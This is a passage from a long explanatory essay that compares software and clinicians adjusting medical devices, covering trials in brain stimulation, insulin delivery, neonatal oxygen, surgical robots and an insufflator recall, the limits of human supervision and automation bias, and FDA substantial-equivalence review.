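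The trial's most useful comparison here is between its two modes, although both are software. Clinicians followed the same steps to set the limits for each mode, so patients had similar limits but quite different adjustment rules. The slow rule had better results on every measure in the table. With so few patients, the difference between 5 in 40 and 8 in 35 could easily be due to chance, and Bronte-Stewart and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that the limits alone determine how patients fare.

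Other studies of adaptive stimulation are much smaller. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients used each form of stimulation for two weeks. Overall well-being improved on average, but in some cases electrical interference in the signal made the software adjust wrongly.

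*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (2026) shows that a blinded comparison is possible. Software timed the stimulation to the patient's steps, and patients fell less often than on continuous stimulation. Neither they nor the researchers assessing them knew which form was running, but only three people completed the blinded phase.

### Automatic insulin delivery

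Insulin pumps have been tested in randomised trials, although the patient usually makes the manual adjustments. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to six months on either a closed-loop system called Control-IQ (112 people) or an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor (56 people). The ordinary pumps did not adjust insulin automatically, according to the medical news site the limbic, so those patients had to read the sensor and decide for themselves.

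The share of time that patients' glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% with the ordinary pump. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about two and a half hours a day. Patients on the closed loop also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one patient on the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that occurs when the body has too little insulin.

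The trial tested treatments as people use them, without requiring the same dose limits in both groups. The program also adjusted doses through the night, while people adjusting their own doses slept. Some of the benefit probably comes from the number of adjustments and some from their quality, but the trial could not separate the two.

Later trials of the same system had similar results. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven of them, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found that patients spent 11.75 percentage points more time in the target range (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). Daytime low glucose, the measure that matters most for immediate safety, did not improve significantly.

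Serious harms are rarer, and the evidence about them is poor. Another 2025 meta-analysis, *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, counted 19 episodes of severe low glucose among 841 young people, with no clear difference between automated and other treatment. It also found eight cases of ketoacidosis, seven of them in the automated groups, and estimated that the rate was 2.24 times as high with automated treatment (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). That ratio rests on very few cases. If the groups had been equally large and equally at risk, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about 7% of the time.

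The excess could plausibly be real for a reason that may have little to do with how the software chooses doses. A pump user can develop ketoacidosis within hours if the tube under the skin blocks or falls out. Software that responds to rising glucose by increasing the dose cannot help, because the insulin does not reach the body. If some of the young people in the comparison groups injected their insulin, part of the difference could come from comparing pumps with injections.

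The newest reviews also find differences between automatic systems. Perrini (2026), in *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, reports that commercial products achieve different levels of glucose control in randomised trials. Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes*, found that both the size of the benefit and the certainty of the evidence vary. "Software" is therefore too broad a category to compare with "people", and a hospital cannot assume that good results with one system will carry over to another.

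In *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals* (June 2026), Olsen, Liarakos and colleagues combined trials in which the alternative to the software was probably hospital staff. Automated delivery reduced high glucose without causing more low glucose. The trials rarely reported other health outcomes, and there were too few data from intensive care for a meta-analysis.

### Oxygen for preterm infants and for adults

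A baby born before 28 weeks usually needs extra oxygen. Too little can damage the brain or the bowel, and too much can damage the lungs and the retina. Nurses watch the baby's blood oxygen saturation and adjust the oxygen concentration in the gas she breathes, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. Because these babies breathe irregularly, the right concentration can change within a minute, and nurses cannot always keep up.

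Researchers have repeatedly shown that software keeps oxygen saturation in the target range longer than nurses do. *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, a 2025 review, found 16 such studies of babies breathing without a tube in the windpipe. Twelve were crossover studies, in which each baby spends a period under each method. This design works well for measuring saturation, but because each baby receives both methods, researchers cannot attribute a death or an eye injury weeks later to either one.

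The FiO2-C trial was designed to test whether better oxygen saturation led to healthier babies. Its protocol, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen* (Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to equal limits than any other study described here. Each hospital had to use the same saturation target range for both groups, within 87% to 95%. Both groups had the same type of ventilator wherever possible, with the automatic function switched off for the manual group. The shared range was a target for the patient's blood, not a limit on the device setting, but a nurse and the software using the same machine would normally have had the same range of oxygen concentrations available.

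*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in 32 intensive care units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK from 2018 to 2023. The main outcome was whether a baby died or developed any of three serious complications. The table gives the results.

| Outcome | Software and nurses | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
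| Death or any of the complications below | 206 of 534 (39%) | 222 of 538 (41%) |
| Death | 48 of 536 (9%) | 50 of 541 (9%) |
| Necrotising enterocolitis (a severe bowel disease) | 27 of 538 (5%) | 36 of 542 (7%) |
| Bronchopulmonary dysplasia (chronic lung disease) | 104 of 486 (21%) | 110 of 485 (23%) |
| Severe retinopathy (damage to the retina) | 86 of 491 (18%) | 95 of 496 (19%) |
| Serious adverse events reported | 197 | 192 |

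Every complication was slightly less common with the software, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Franz and colleagues concluded that automatic control did not improve outcomes and that hospitals might consider it a safe way to reduce nurses' workload. They also reported four serious software malfunctions, none of which caused apparent harm to the babies, and advised testing each algorithm before routine use.

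The trial found no difference, but it did not prove that the two methods are equal. The researchers had planned for 2,340 babies and stopped at 1,082 because recruitment was slow. Given the confidence interval, software could plausibly have prevented a bad outcome in about 10 babies per 100 or caused one in about 5 per 100. For deaths alone, the range is roughly 4 fewer to 3 more per 100. The researchers had hoped for a relative reduction of one eighth, which would have lowered the rate of bad outcomes from 41% to 36%, and the data do not exclude a reduction of that size.

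The automatic group also had some human adjustment. Under the protocol, nurses were encouraged to step in whenever the software's choice looked poor, and instructed to change the settings or pause the software if it made the oxygen swing up and down. The trial therefore compared nurses with nurses who had software to help them. Nurses may have caught some of the software's mistakes before they affected the babies.

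The hospitals used three different ventilators. Andreas Flemmer, a neonatologist who took part, says in the LMU Munich news item *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026) that the ventilator used on his wards reduced dangerous lung complications by 35%. If he is right, the adjustment rule mattered and the overall average hid its effect. But comparing three machines separately on several complications gives a good chance of finding one striking result by luck, so another trial would have to confirm this one.

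A newer trial in adults measured whether software improved oxygen saturation, but not whether that improved patients' health. The University of Colorado's medical campus led the trial (CU Anschutz, 2026), which assigned 300 patients at four US hospitals to standard care or to the O2matic PRO100, a device that adjusts oxygen flow automatically. The automatic group spent 85% of the time in the target range, compared with 63% for the standard group. According to the maker's announcement, O2matic's *Randomized U.S. Trial Finds Autonomous System Improves Precision of Hospital Oxygen Therapy* (2026), the target was a saturation of 90% to 96%, and the automatic group spent 45% less time below it and 68% less time above it. Serious adverse events did not increase.

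This is a large improvement in control, and adults with lung disease or injuries may well benefit from it. A study of 300 patients is too small to be expected to show a difference in deaths, though. The same kind of evidence had suggested that preterm infants would probably benefit too, but a trial with more than three times as many patients could not confirm it.

### Anaesthesia and blood pressure

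During an operation, software can adjust the dose of anaesthetic based on an index of the patient's brain waves, or adjust the infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure. Trials comparing these systems with anaesthetists mostly measure how much of the time the index or the blood pressure stays within a target range, and they have the same weakness as the oxygen studies.

Average time in range can also mislead because it doesn't show how severe the worst episodes were. Suppose that in a four-hour operation, software keeps blood pressure in range 95% of the time and an anaesthetist 85%, so their patients spend 12 and 36 minutes out of range. If the 12 minutes were a single spell of very low pressure after the software lost its signal, and the 36 were brief, shallow dips, the software's patient would probably have been in more danger. A useful trial would report the length and depth of each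 patient's worst episode as well as the total time out of range.

### Robots that cut bone

The trials so far give software an advantage it would not have in surgery. A nurse cannot adjust one patient's oxygen continuously all night, and a person with diabetes has to sleep, so software can do better just by making adjustments when no person is available. A surgeon using an energy instrument is already watching the tissue for the few seconds each cut takes. Software would have to choose better settings than the surgeon or react faster, and success with insulin or oxygen is weak evidence that it can.

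Robots for hip and knee replacement are a more relevant comparison. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon moves the saw through the bone, and a robotic arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. TSolution One and its predecessor, ROBODOC, move the cutter along the planned path by themselves while the surgeon watches. If Mako and TSolution One worked from the same plan for the same implant, they would have the same cutting boundary and differ in whether the surgeon or the robot moves the tool within it.

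No randomised trial seems to have compared these two kinds of robot directly. Researchers have compared each kind with ordinary hand tools, but subtracting one set of results from the other would be unreliable because the trials took place in different years with different implants and surgeons, and the hand-tool groups would not be alike.

A direct trial would also need to count soft-tissue injuries. The shared boundary determines which bone the cutter removes, so the implants would probably fit about equally well with either method. Differences are more likely in the surrounding muscles, tendons and ligaments, which the boundary does not describe. A surgeon who feels the saw catch on a ligament can stop at once, whereas a milling robot may carry on until the surgeon notices and stops it. On the other hand, a robot does not get tired or push too hard. The researchers would also have to count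 the operations in which the surgeon gave up on the robot and finished by hand, and keep those patients in the robot group for the analysis. Moving them to the other group or leaving them out would remove the robot's worst cases from its results.

### An insufflator that pumped too much gas

Surgeons who operate through small cuts in the abdomen first inflate it with carbon dioxide to make room. A machine called an insufflator measures the pressure and adjusts the gas to keep it at the level the surgeon chose. In January 2026, Olympus told hospitals to stop using three of its models, the UHI, UHI-2 and UHI-3. According to the FDA's *Insufflation Unit Recall*, their software algorithm needed correcting because it could lead to "overpressure events". Too much pressure can force gas into the bloodstream or stop the heart. Olympus had reported two serious injuries and no deaths, and the FDA put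 the recall in its most serious class.

The machine could push the pressure above the level it was supposed to hold, which is a different failure from choosing badly between permitted settings. The second step of the same-limits argument, that the adjuster stays inside the limits, was therefore false. The fault was also shared, since the recall covered every unit of all three models. Olympus had discontinued them years before and had no correction to offer hospitals.

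Long use had not ruled out the problem. The FDA recall database entry *Class 1 Device Recall Olympus High Flow Insufflation Unit* (2026) lists the UHI under a clearance number whose first two digits show that the application was made in 1995.

The successor model, the UHI-4, also had problems. Olympus had distributed 3,136 of them in the US when it recalled the model in 2023 because it could over-inflate the body "with no warning or alarm". The FDA's *Olympus Recalls Olympus High Flow Insufflation Unit Due to Over-Inflation* lists 21 malfunctions, 10 serious injuries and one death. Olympus was still investigating the cause at the time, so the software may or may not have been at fault.

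In *Urgent* (2026), a letter to hospitals, Olympus reported the opposite problem with the same model. The machine's two pressure sensors drift over time, and when their readings differ by more than 7 mmHg, the machine shuts off its front panel and stops the gas. Olympus had received 324 complaints about this since October 2019, including two of serious injuries. Stopping is a sensible fallback when the sensors may be wrong, but the abdomen then slowly deflates and the surgeon loses her view, perhaps while she is cutting. Comparing the sensors also can't detect drift that affects both equally. If both read 6 mmHg too high, the machine would hold the pressure 6 mmHg too low.

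These reports cannot show whether software regulates gas less safely than a person would, because nobody knows how many operations with the machines went well, hospitals do not report every malfunction, and there is no comparison group of patients whose surgeons controlled the gas by hand. They do show that such failures happen and can go on for years.

### Rare harms, blinding, measurements and funding

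Trials of this size could not have caught faults as rare as the insufflator's. Trials can detect a large difference in expected harm, but they are a poor way to find out about the worst case. In the earlier invented example, surgeons burned 20 patients in 10,000 and software burned 10. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. FiO2-C took more than five years to enrol 1,082. Operations are much more common than extremely premature births, so a surgical trial could recruit faster, but enrolling 47,000 patients would still be a huge undertaking to test one change to one instrument.

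Blinding is difficult because staff can see whether a person or software is adjusting the device. In FiO2-C, the doctors, nurses and parents all knew which babies had the software, although the specialists who examined the babies' eyes did not. This knowledge can bias the results in either direction. Nurses in the manual group were trained in careful oxygen control and knew researchers were watching, so they may have done better than nurses on an ordinary night shift, which would make the software look less useful. Patients in ADAPT-PD had volunteered for a new treatment and judged it themselves, which probably made the software look better. This bias is more likely to affect patients' diary entries about how well the day went than counts of deaths, which are hard to misjudge.

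Measurements such as time in range can also mislead because the sensor that guides the software often supplies the trial's data. Suppose an oxygen sensor reads 4 percentage points too high. The software adjusts the oxygen until the reading is 93%, and the trial records the patient as in the target range, although her true saturation is 89%. A nurse using the same sensor could make the same mistake, but might also notice that the patient is confused or turning blue and give more oxygen. The trial would then record the nurse's better decision as time above the range. Researchers can avoid this by checking the results with a separate measurement, such as a blood test.

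Funding from device makers is a reason for caution, but it explains less of the difference between studies' results than one might expect. Medtronic ran ADAPT-PD, employed some of the people who wrote up its methods, and designed the questionnaire that asked patients which treatment they preferred. A company in that position has many chances to make choices that favour its product, such as the threshold for success. But the German government paid for FiO2-C and the US Department of War paid for the trial in adults, and their main results still differ. The adult trial measured how well the software hit its target, while FiO2-C measured whether the babies were healthier. For a buyer who wants to know whether a device is safer, what the researchers measured matters more than who paid them, though both are worth checking.

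## What a supervising clinician adds

In most of the trials of automatic adjustment, a person still supervised the software. Nurses could overrule the oxygen software, for example, and a surgeon using the automatic version of the imagined instrument would still be holding it. A manufacturer may count this person as a protection against software errors. How much she protects the patient depends on what she can see, how long she has to act, and whether months of watching the software work correctly have made her worse at noticing errors.

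### Approving, watching and answering alarms

A clinician can supervise software by approving each change before it happens, by watching and being able to stop it, or by doing other work until an alarm sounds.

| Form of supervision | What the clinician can catch | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each change | A bad choice, before it reaches the patient | Bad choices among changes that come too often or too fast to consider |
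| Watching, able to stop | An error that develops slowly and has visible effects | An error that injures within a second or two, or that comes after a long uneventful stretch |
| Answering an alarm | A fault that the designers anticipated and a sensor detects | Any fault that doesn't set off the alarm |

Clinician approval suits decisions that are rare and can wait. A surgeon can study a bone-milling plan for as long as she likes before the robot starts. But an insulin pump that revised its dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, many while the patient slept. If an energy instrument's software changed the power ten times a second during a 4.5-second cut, the surgeon would have 45 changes to approve, and in practice she would approve them all at once by pressing the switch.

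A supervising clinician can prevent an injury only if she can react before it happens. Suppose a surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice that something looks wrong and release the switch. If excess power takes 4 seconds to burn the neighbouring bowel, she can prevent the burn, but if it takes 1 second she can't, however carefully she watches. The speed of the software matters just as much. The slower mode of the ADAPT-PD brain stimulator takes two and a half minutes to increase stimulation, so a clinician standing by could interrupt it partway. The faster mode switches in a quarter of a second, so she could judge only the results.

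The surgeon also needs information that would reveal a software error. With the adaptive shears, she cannot see the thermal reading that guides the software, and the tone changes only when the software lowers the power. If the software fails to lower the power when it should, she hears nothing unusual. Alarms have the same weakness, and the Olympus insufflator, for example, could over-inflate a patient without warning.

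### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the difficulty with human supervision before most of these devices existed. Designers automated a process because they thought the human operator was unreliable, then relied on the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

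Bainbridge argued that taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong. But people lose skills they don't use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The expert may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether strange readings come from the original fault or from the correction.

A supervising clinician may also know too little about what has been happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds has no time to do this. A surgeon in the middle of an operation is better prepared because she already knows the patient's anatomy, but a nurse who comes from another room to answer an alarm may not be.

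Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Good automation can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it. Suppose a baby's lung is slowly collapsing, and the software keeps her saturation at 92% by raising her oxygen from 30% to 70% over two hours. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would notice having to turn it up repeatedly, but one glancing at the saturation would see nothing wrong. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in the variables they control, and that they make their failures obvious.

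Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the best automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

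The FDA now asks makers of closed-loop devices to consider four hazards. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automatic system's output or actions without checking them. *Complacency* means monitoring a device less often or less carefully because the user doesn't expect it to fail. *Loss of situational awareness* means knowing less about the patient or the device because the device has taken over the decisions. *Skill degradation* is a decline in a person's ability to make and carry out those decisions herself. The first two make a supervisor less likely to notice an error, and the other two make her less able to deal with it.

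### Experiments with people who supervise software

Much of the early experimental evidence comes from simulated cockpits. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer towards a target and manage fuel by hand while software watched four gauges for malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the participants were supposed to catch any the software missed. For half the participants, the software always caught the same number, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

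Participants whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software was consistent caught far fewer. Within the consistent group, it made no significant difference whether the software was good or mediocre, which suggests that predictability itself made people less vigilant. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the consistent group improved but still did worse than the other group.

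Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported similar results from 40 participants, with the gap appearing after about 20 minutes. They also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This is encouraging for a surgeon looking straight at the tissue, but less so for an anaesthetist or a nurse with several tasks. However, participants in these experiments met several failures an hour, whereas a surgeon who does 200 operations a year with software that errs once in 1,000 operations would meet one error every five years, on average.

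For the NASA report *Automation*, Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, asked 80 students to track a target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automatic aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do, and half worked without it. The researchers warned the students who had the aid that it was sometimes wrong and that the gauges never were.

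The aid did not report six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. Students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain why they followed the wrong instructions. Telling supervisors that software is fallible is evidently not enough to make them check it.

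Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained more from the many correct prompts than they lost from the few wrong ones. The real advantage may be larger, since students without the aid seem to have received full marks on the six events for which the others got wrong instructions. A person can therefore perform better with a program than alone, even though the person is poor at catching the program's errors.

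The students caught about 59% of the events the aid missed and rejected about 35% of its wrong instructions. The exact rates may not apply to surgeons, since the students were not professionals and nobody's life was at stake, but it is unwise to assume without testing that a trained supervisor would catch 90% of errors.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

The best-known medical evidence on loss of skill is about detecting abnormal growths rather than adjusting devices. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors do without this help once they are used to it.

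Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, as part of a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

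There are several reasons for doubt. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had only changed their habits. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the study didn't measure.

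The fall was also much larger for the five female doctors (37.5% to 22.4%) than for the 14 male doctors (25.2% to 22.4%), whose drop was small enough to be chance. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period often have lower rates in the next even if nothing else changes, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

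In the journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the fall as "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who can rely on software to spot growths practise spotting them less and put their effort into other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They thought this would be harmful only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the software off and separate audits of results with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

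A prospective Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

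| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial counted polyps by their apparent size, without laboratory confirmation that they were adenomas.

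Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish arrangement is more worrying for surgery, because surgeons at a hospital that bought both versions of the imagined instrument would switch between them. A surgeon whose software drops into its fallback mode mid-operation would be in a similar position.

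Longer use doesn't seem to cause a steady decline either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre. Detection without AI did not fall, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. However, the research team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, and there is some for a temporary loss of attention.

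Even a temporary loss of skill could distort trials that compare software with people. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI arrived. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appeared to help even though both rates were lower than before. If a hospital tested the two versions of the surgical instrument on alternate days, the surgeons' manual results might worsen in the same way, and the software would look better than it should.

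### Counting the errors a supervisor catches

How much a supervising surgeon protects patients depends on how many of the software's errors she catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software on a surgical instrument makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 operations, and that every error harms the patient unless the surgeon catches it. In 10,000 operations, the software will make about 10 errors. If the surgeon catches 90% of them, about 1 patient will be harmed, and if she catches 40%, about 6 will be.

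When software improves, harm may not fall as much as the error rate does, because surgeons may supervise it less closely. Suppose an early version makes an error in one of every 100 operations, and surgeons who distrust it catch 90% of its errors. That leaves 10 injuries in 10,000 operations. An improved version makes a tenth as many errors, but surgeons trust it and catch only 40% of them. That leaves 6 injuries, so a 90% reduction in software errors reduces injuries by only 40%.

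Supervisors also interfere when nothing is wrong. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the surgeon catches, *w* the share of sound operations in which she wrongly overrides the software, and *k* the chance that a wrong override harms the patient, then the risk of harm per operation is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*wk*.

Suppose the surgeon wrongly overrides the software in 2% of operations where it is working correctly, perhaps by stopping before a vessel has fully sealed, and 1% of these overrides cause harm. They would add about 2 harms per 10,000 operations.

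| Software's error rate | Supervisor | Harms from missed errors | Harms from wrong overrides | Total in 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Catches 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Catches 40% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Catches 90% | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Catches 40% | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |

With the less reliable software, both supervisors prevent more harm than they cause. When the software errs only once in 10,000 operations, even the vigilant surgeon causes more harm than she prevents on average, because she has almost no errors to catch. She could still be worth having in case a shared fault suddenly raised the error rate for every patient. If an update made the software err in 1 operation in 50, a surgeon who caught 40% of the errors would prevent 80 injuries in 10,000 operations.

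### What people gain from automation

The catch rate doesn't measure what a clinician can do with the attention that software frees. In another experiment from 1992, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 young adults three simulated flight tasks. Eighteen of them did all three tasks manually for ten minutes, then had software take over one task for ten minutes, then returned to manual control for ten more. They went through this sequence four times. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. People did no worse when they returned to manual control, but ten minutes is too short to say much about years of use. A surgeon who no longer has to think about power might pay closer attention to a nearby nerve.

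A computer's help doesn't always free people's attention. Skitka's students did not track the target significantly better with the aid, and they found the work just as hard. Bainbridge described an experiment in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A surgeon who works out the right power herself and then compares it with the software's choice would also have two jobs.

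Software also removes some human errors, such as turning a dial the wrong way or making a mistake when tired. The FDA lists less human error and less mental overload among the possible benefits of closed-loop devices. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a July 2026 review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found more adenomas when colonoscopy uses AI. But it also cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Removing them exposes patients to procedures they may not need.

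There is less evidence about what happens when clinicians overrule software that adjusts a device. The main results of the FiO2-C oxygen trial, for example, don't show how often the nurses helped or harmed patients by stepping in. Doctors may also resist software that could help them. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that dislike of the system might partly explain why the experienced doctors gained nothing from it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

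### When supervision protects the patient

Supervision protects patients when the clinician can see an error independently of the software, has time to respond, and can put the device into a safe state. A surgeon watching a robot mill bone often meets all three conditions. The cutter moves along a path she has approved, she can see where it is, and if she stops it, the bone stays uncut for a while. She can do much less about a power surge that burns tissue in half a second, or about a sensor fault when the display she relies on uses the same sensor. In these cases, writing "the surgeon supervises" in the instructions adds little protection, though it may affect who takes the blame. A separate circuit that cuts the power would protect the patient more.

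Because stopping halfway through a seal can cause bleeding, the surgeon also has to know how to finish the seal by hand. A hospital that wants her to have this skill should let her use the manual version regularly or practice on a simulator. Training with the software may do no harm in itself. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors and relied on existing records.

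A manufacturer can measure the catch rate fairly cheaply because it does not have to wait for real errors. It could plant 100 faults in simulated operations and count how many the surgeons stop in time. If they stopped 90, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 84% to 96%, and if they stopped 40, it would be about 30% to 50%, so even this small test would distinguish the two supervisors in the example. The test would overstate the catch rate if faults came up every few minutes, since people who expect faults look for them. A better version would hide an occasional fault in long sessions of ordinary work, while the surgeons had other tasks.

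## How regulators treat a change from surgeon to software

When a surgeon turns an energy instrument up from level 3 to level 5, no device regulator reviews her decision. In the US, states license doctors, hospitals decide which operations each surgeon may perform, and courts compare her conduct with professional standards. Federal device law lets doctors use a legally sold device as they judge best for a patient. If software in the generator makes the same change, the adjustment is a function of the device, and the manufacturer must satisfy the FDA about that function before selling the instrument.

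The FDA reviews the manual version too, but it can assume that a trained surgeon will choose sensibly within the range. It can check, for example, that the generator delivers level 3 when the surgeon selects level 3. Nobody has to submit evidence of how well surgeons choose. When software takes over that choice, the FDA reviews the choice as well, even though the limits have not changed.

Software can also help control an instrument without making the surgeon's decisions. Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, placed robots that scale down a surgeon's hand movements at Level 0 of the autonomy scale, because the output still represents the movement she wants. A regulator can test such a robot against her commands. At a scale of 5 to 1, for example, the tip should move 1 mm when she moves her hand 5 mm. An automatic power setting has no such command behind it, so testers would have to compare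 it with what a good surgeon would have chosen, and good surgeons may disagree.

### Substantial equivalence, step by step

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class II devices reach the market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA works through five questions:

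1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
5. If they raise no different questions, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The FDA regards a question as different if it did not arise with the predicate and is a significant concern with the new device. A device that fails at step 2 or step 4 automatically falls into Class III. Its manufacturer can apply for premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials, or file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put a new type of device into Class I or II and attach conditions. If the FDA grants the request, later devices can use that device as their predicate.

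The two versions of the imagined energy instrument pass the first two steps easily, because the manual version is on sale and surgeons use both to cut and seal the same tissue. They differ at step 3, because only one contains an adjustment algorithm, and step 4 is the hardest to settle.

The manufacturer's strongest argument is that both versions raise the same questions: whether the instrument seals vessels, how far the heat spreads, and whether the power ever exceeds the maximum. Bench and animal tests can answer these for either version. The manufacturer can also argue that a badly chosen power is already a hazard of the manual version, so the software changes only how often it happens, which step 5 covers. Surgical devices also already use automatic feedback. A white paper from SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, mentions energy devices that respond to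 the electrical impedance of tissue and staplers that sense how compressed it is.

A sceptical reviewer could answer that the software raises questions the manual version did not, such as how it handles a false reading, whether the surgeon can recognise a bad choice and take over in time, and whether she will still be able to set the power herself after years of not doing so. The FDA accepted the general point in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, warning that less clinician involvement can create new types of hazardous situations.

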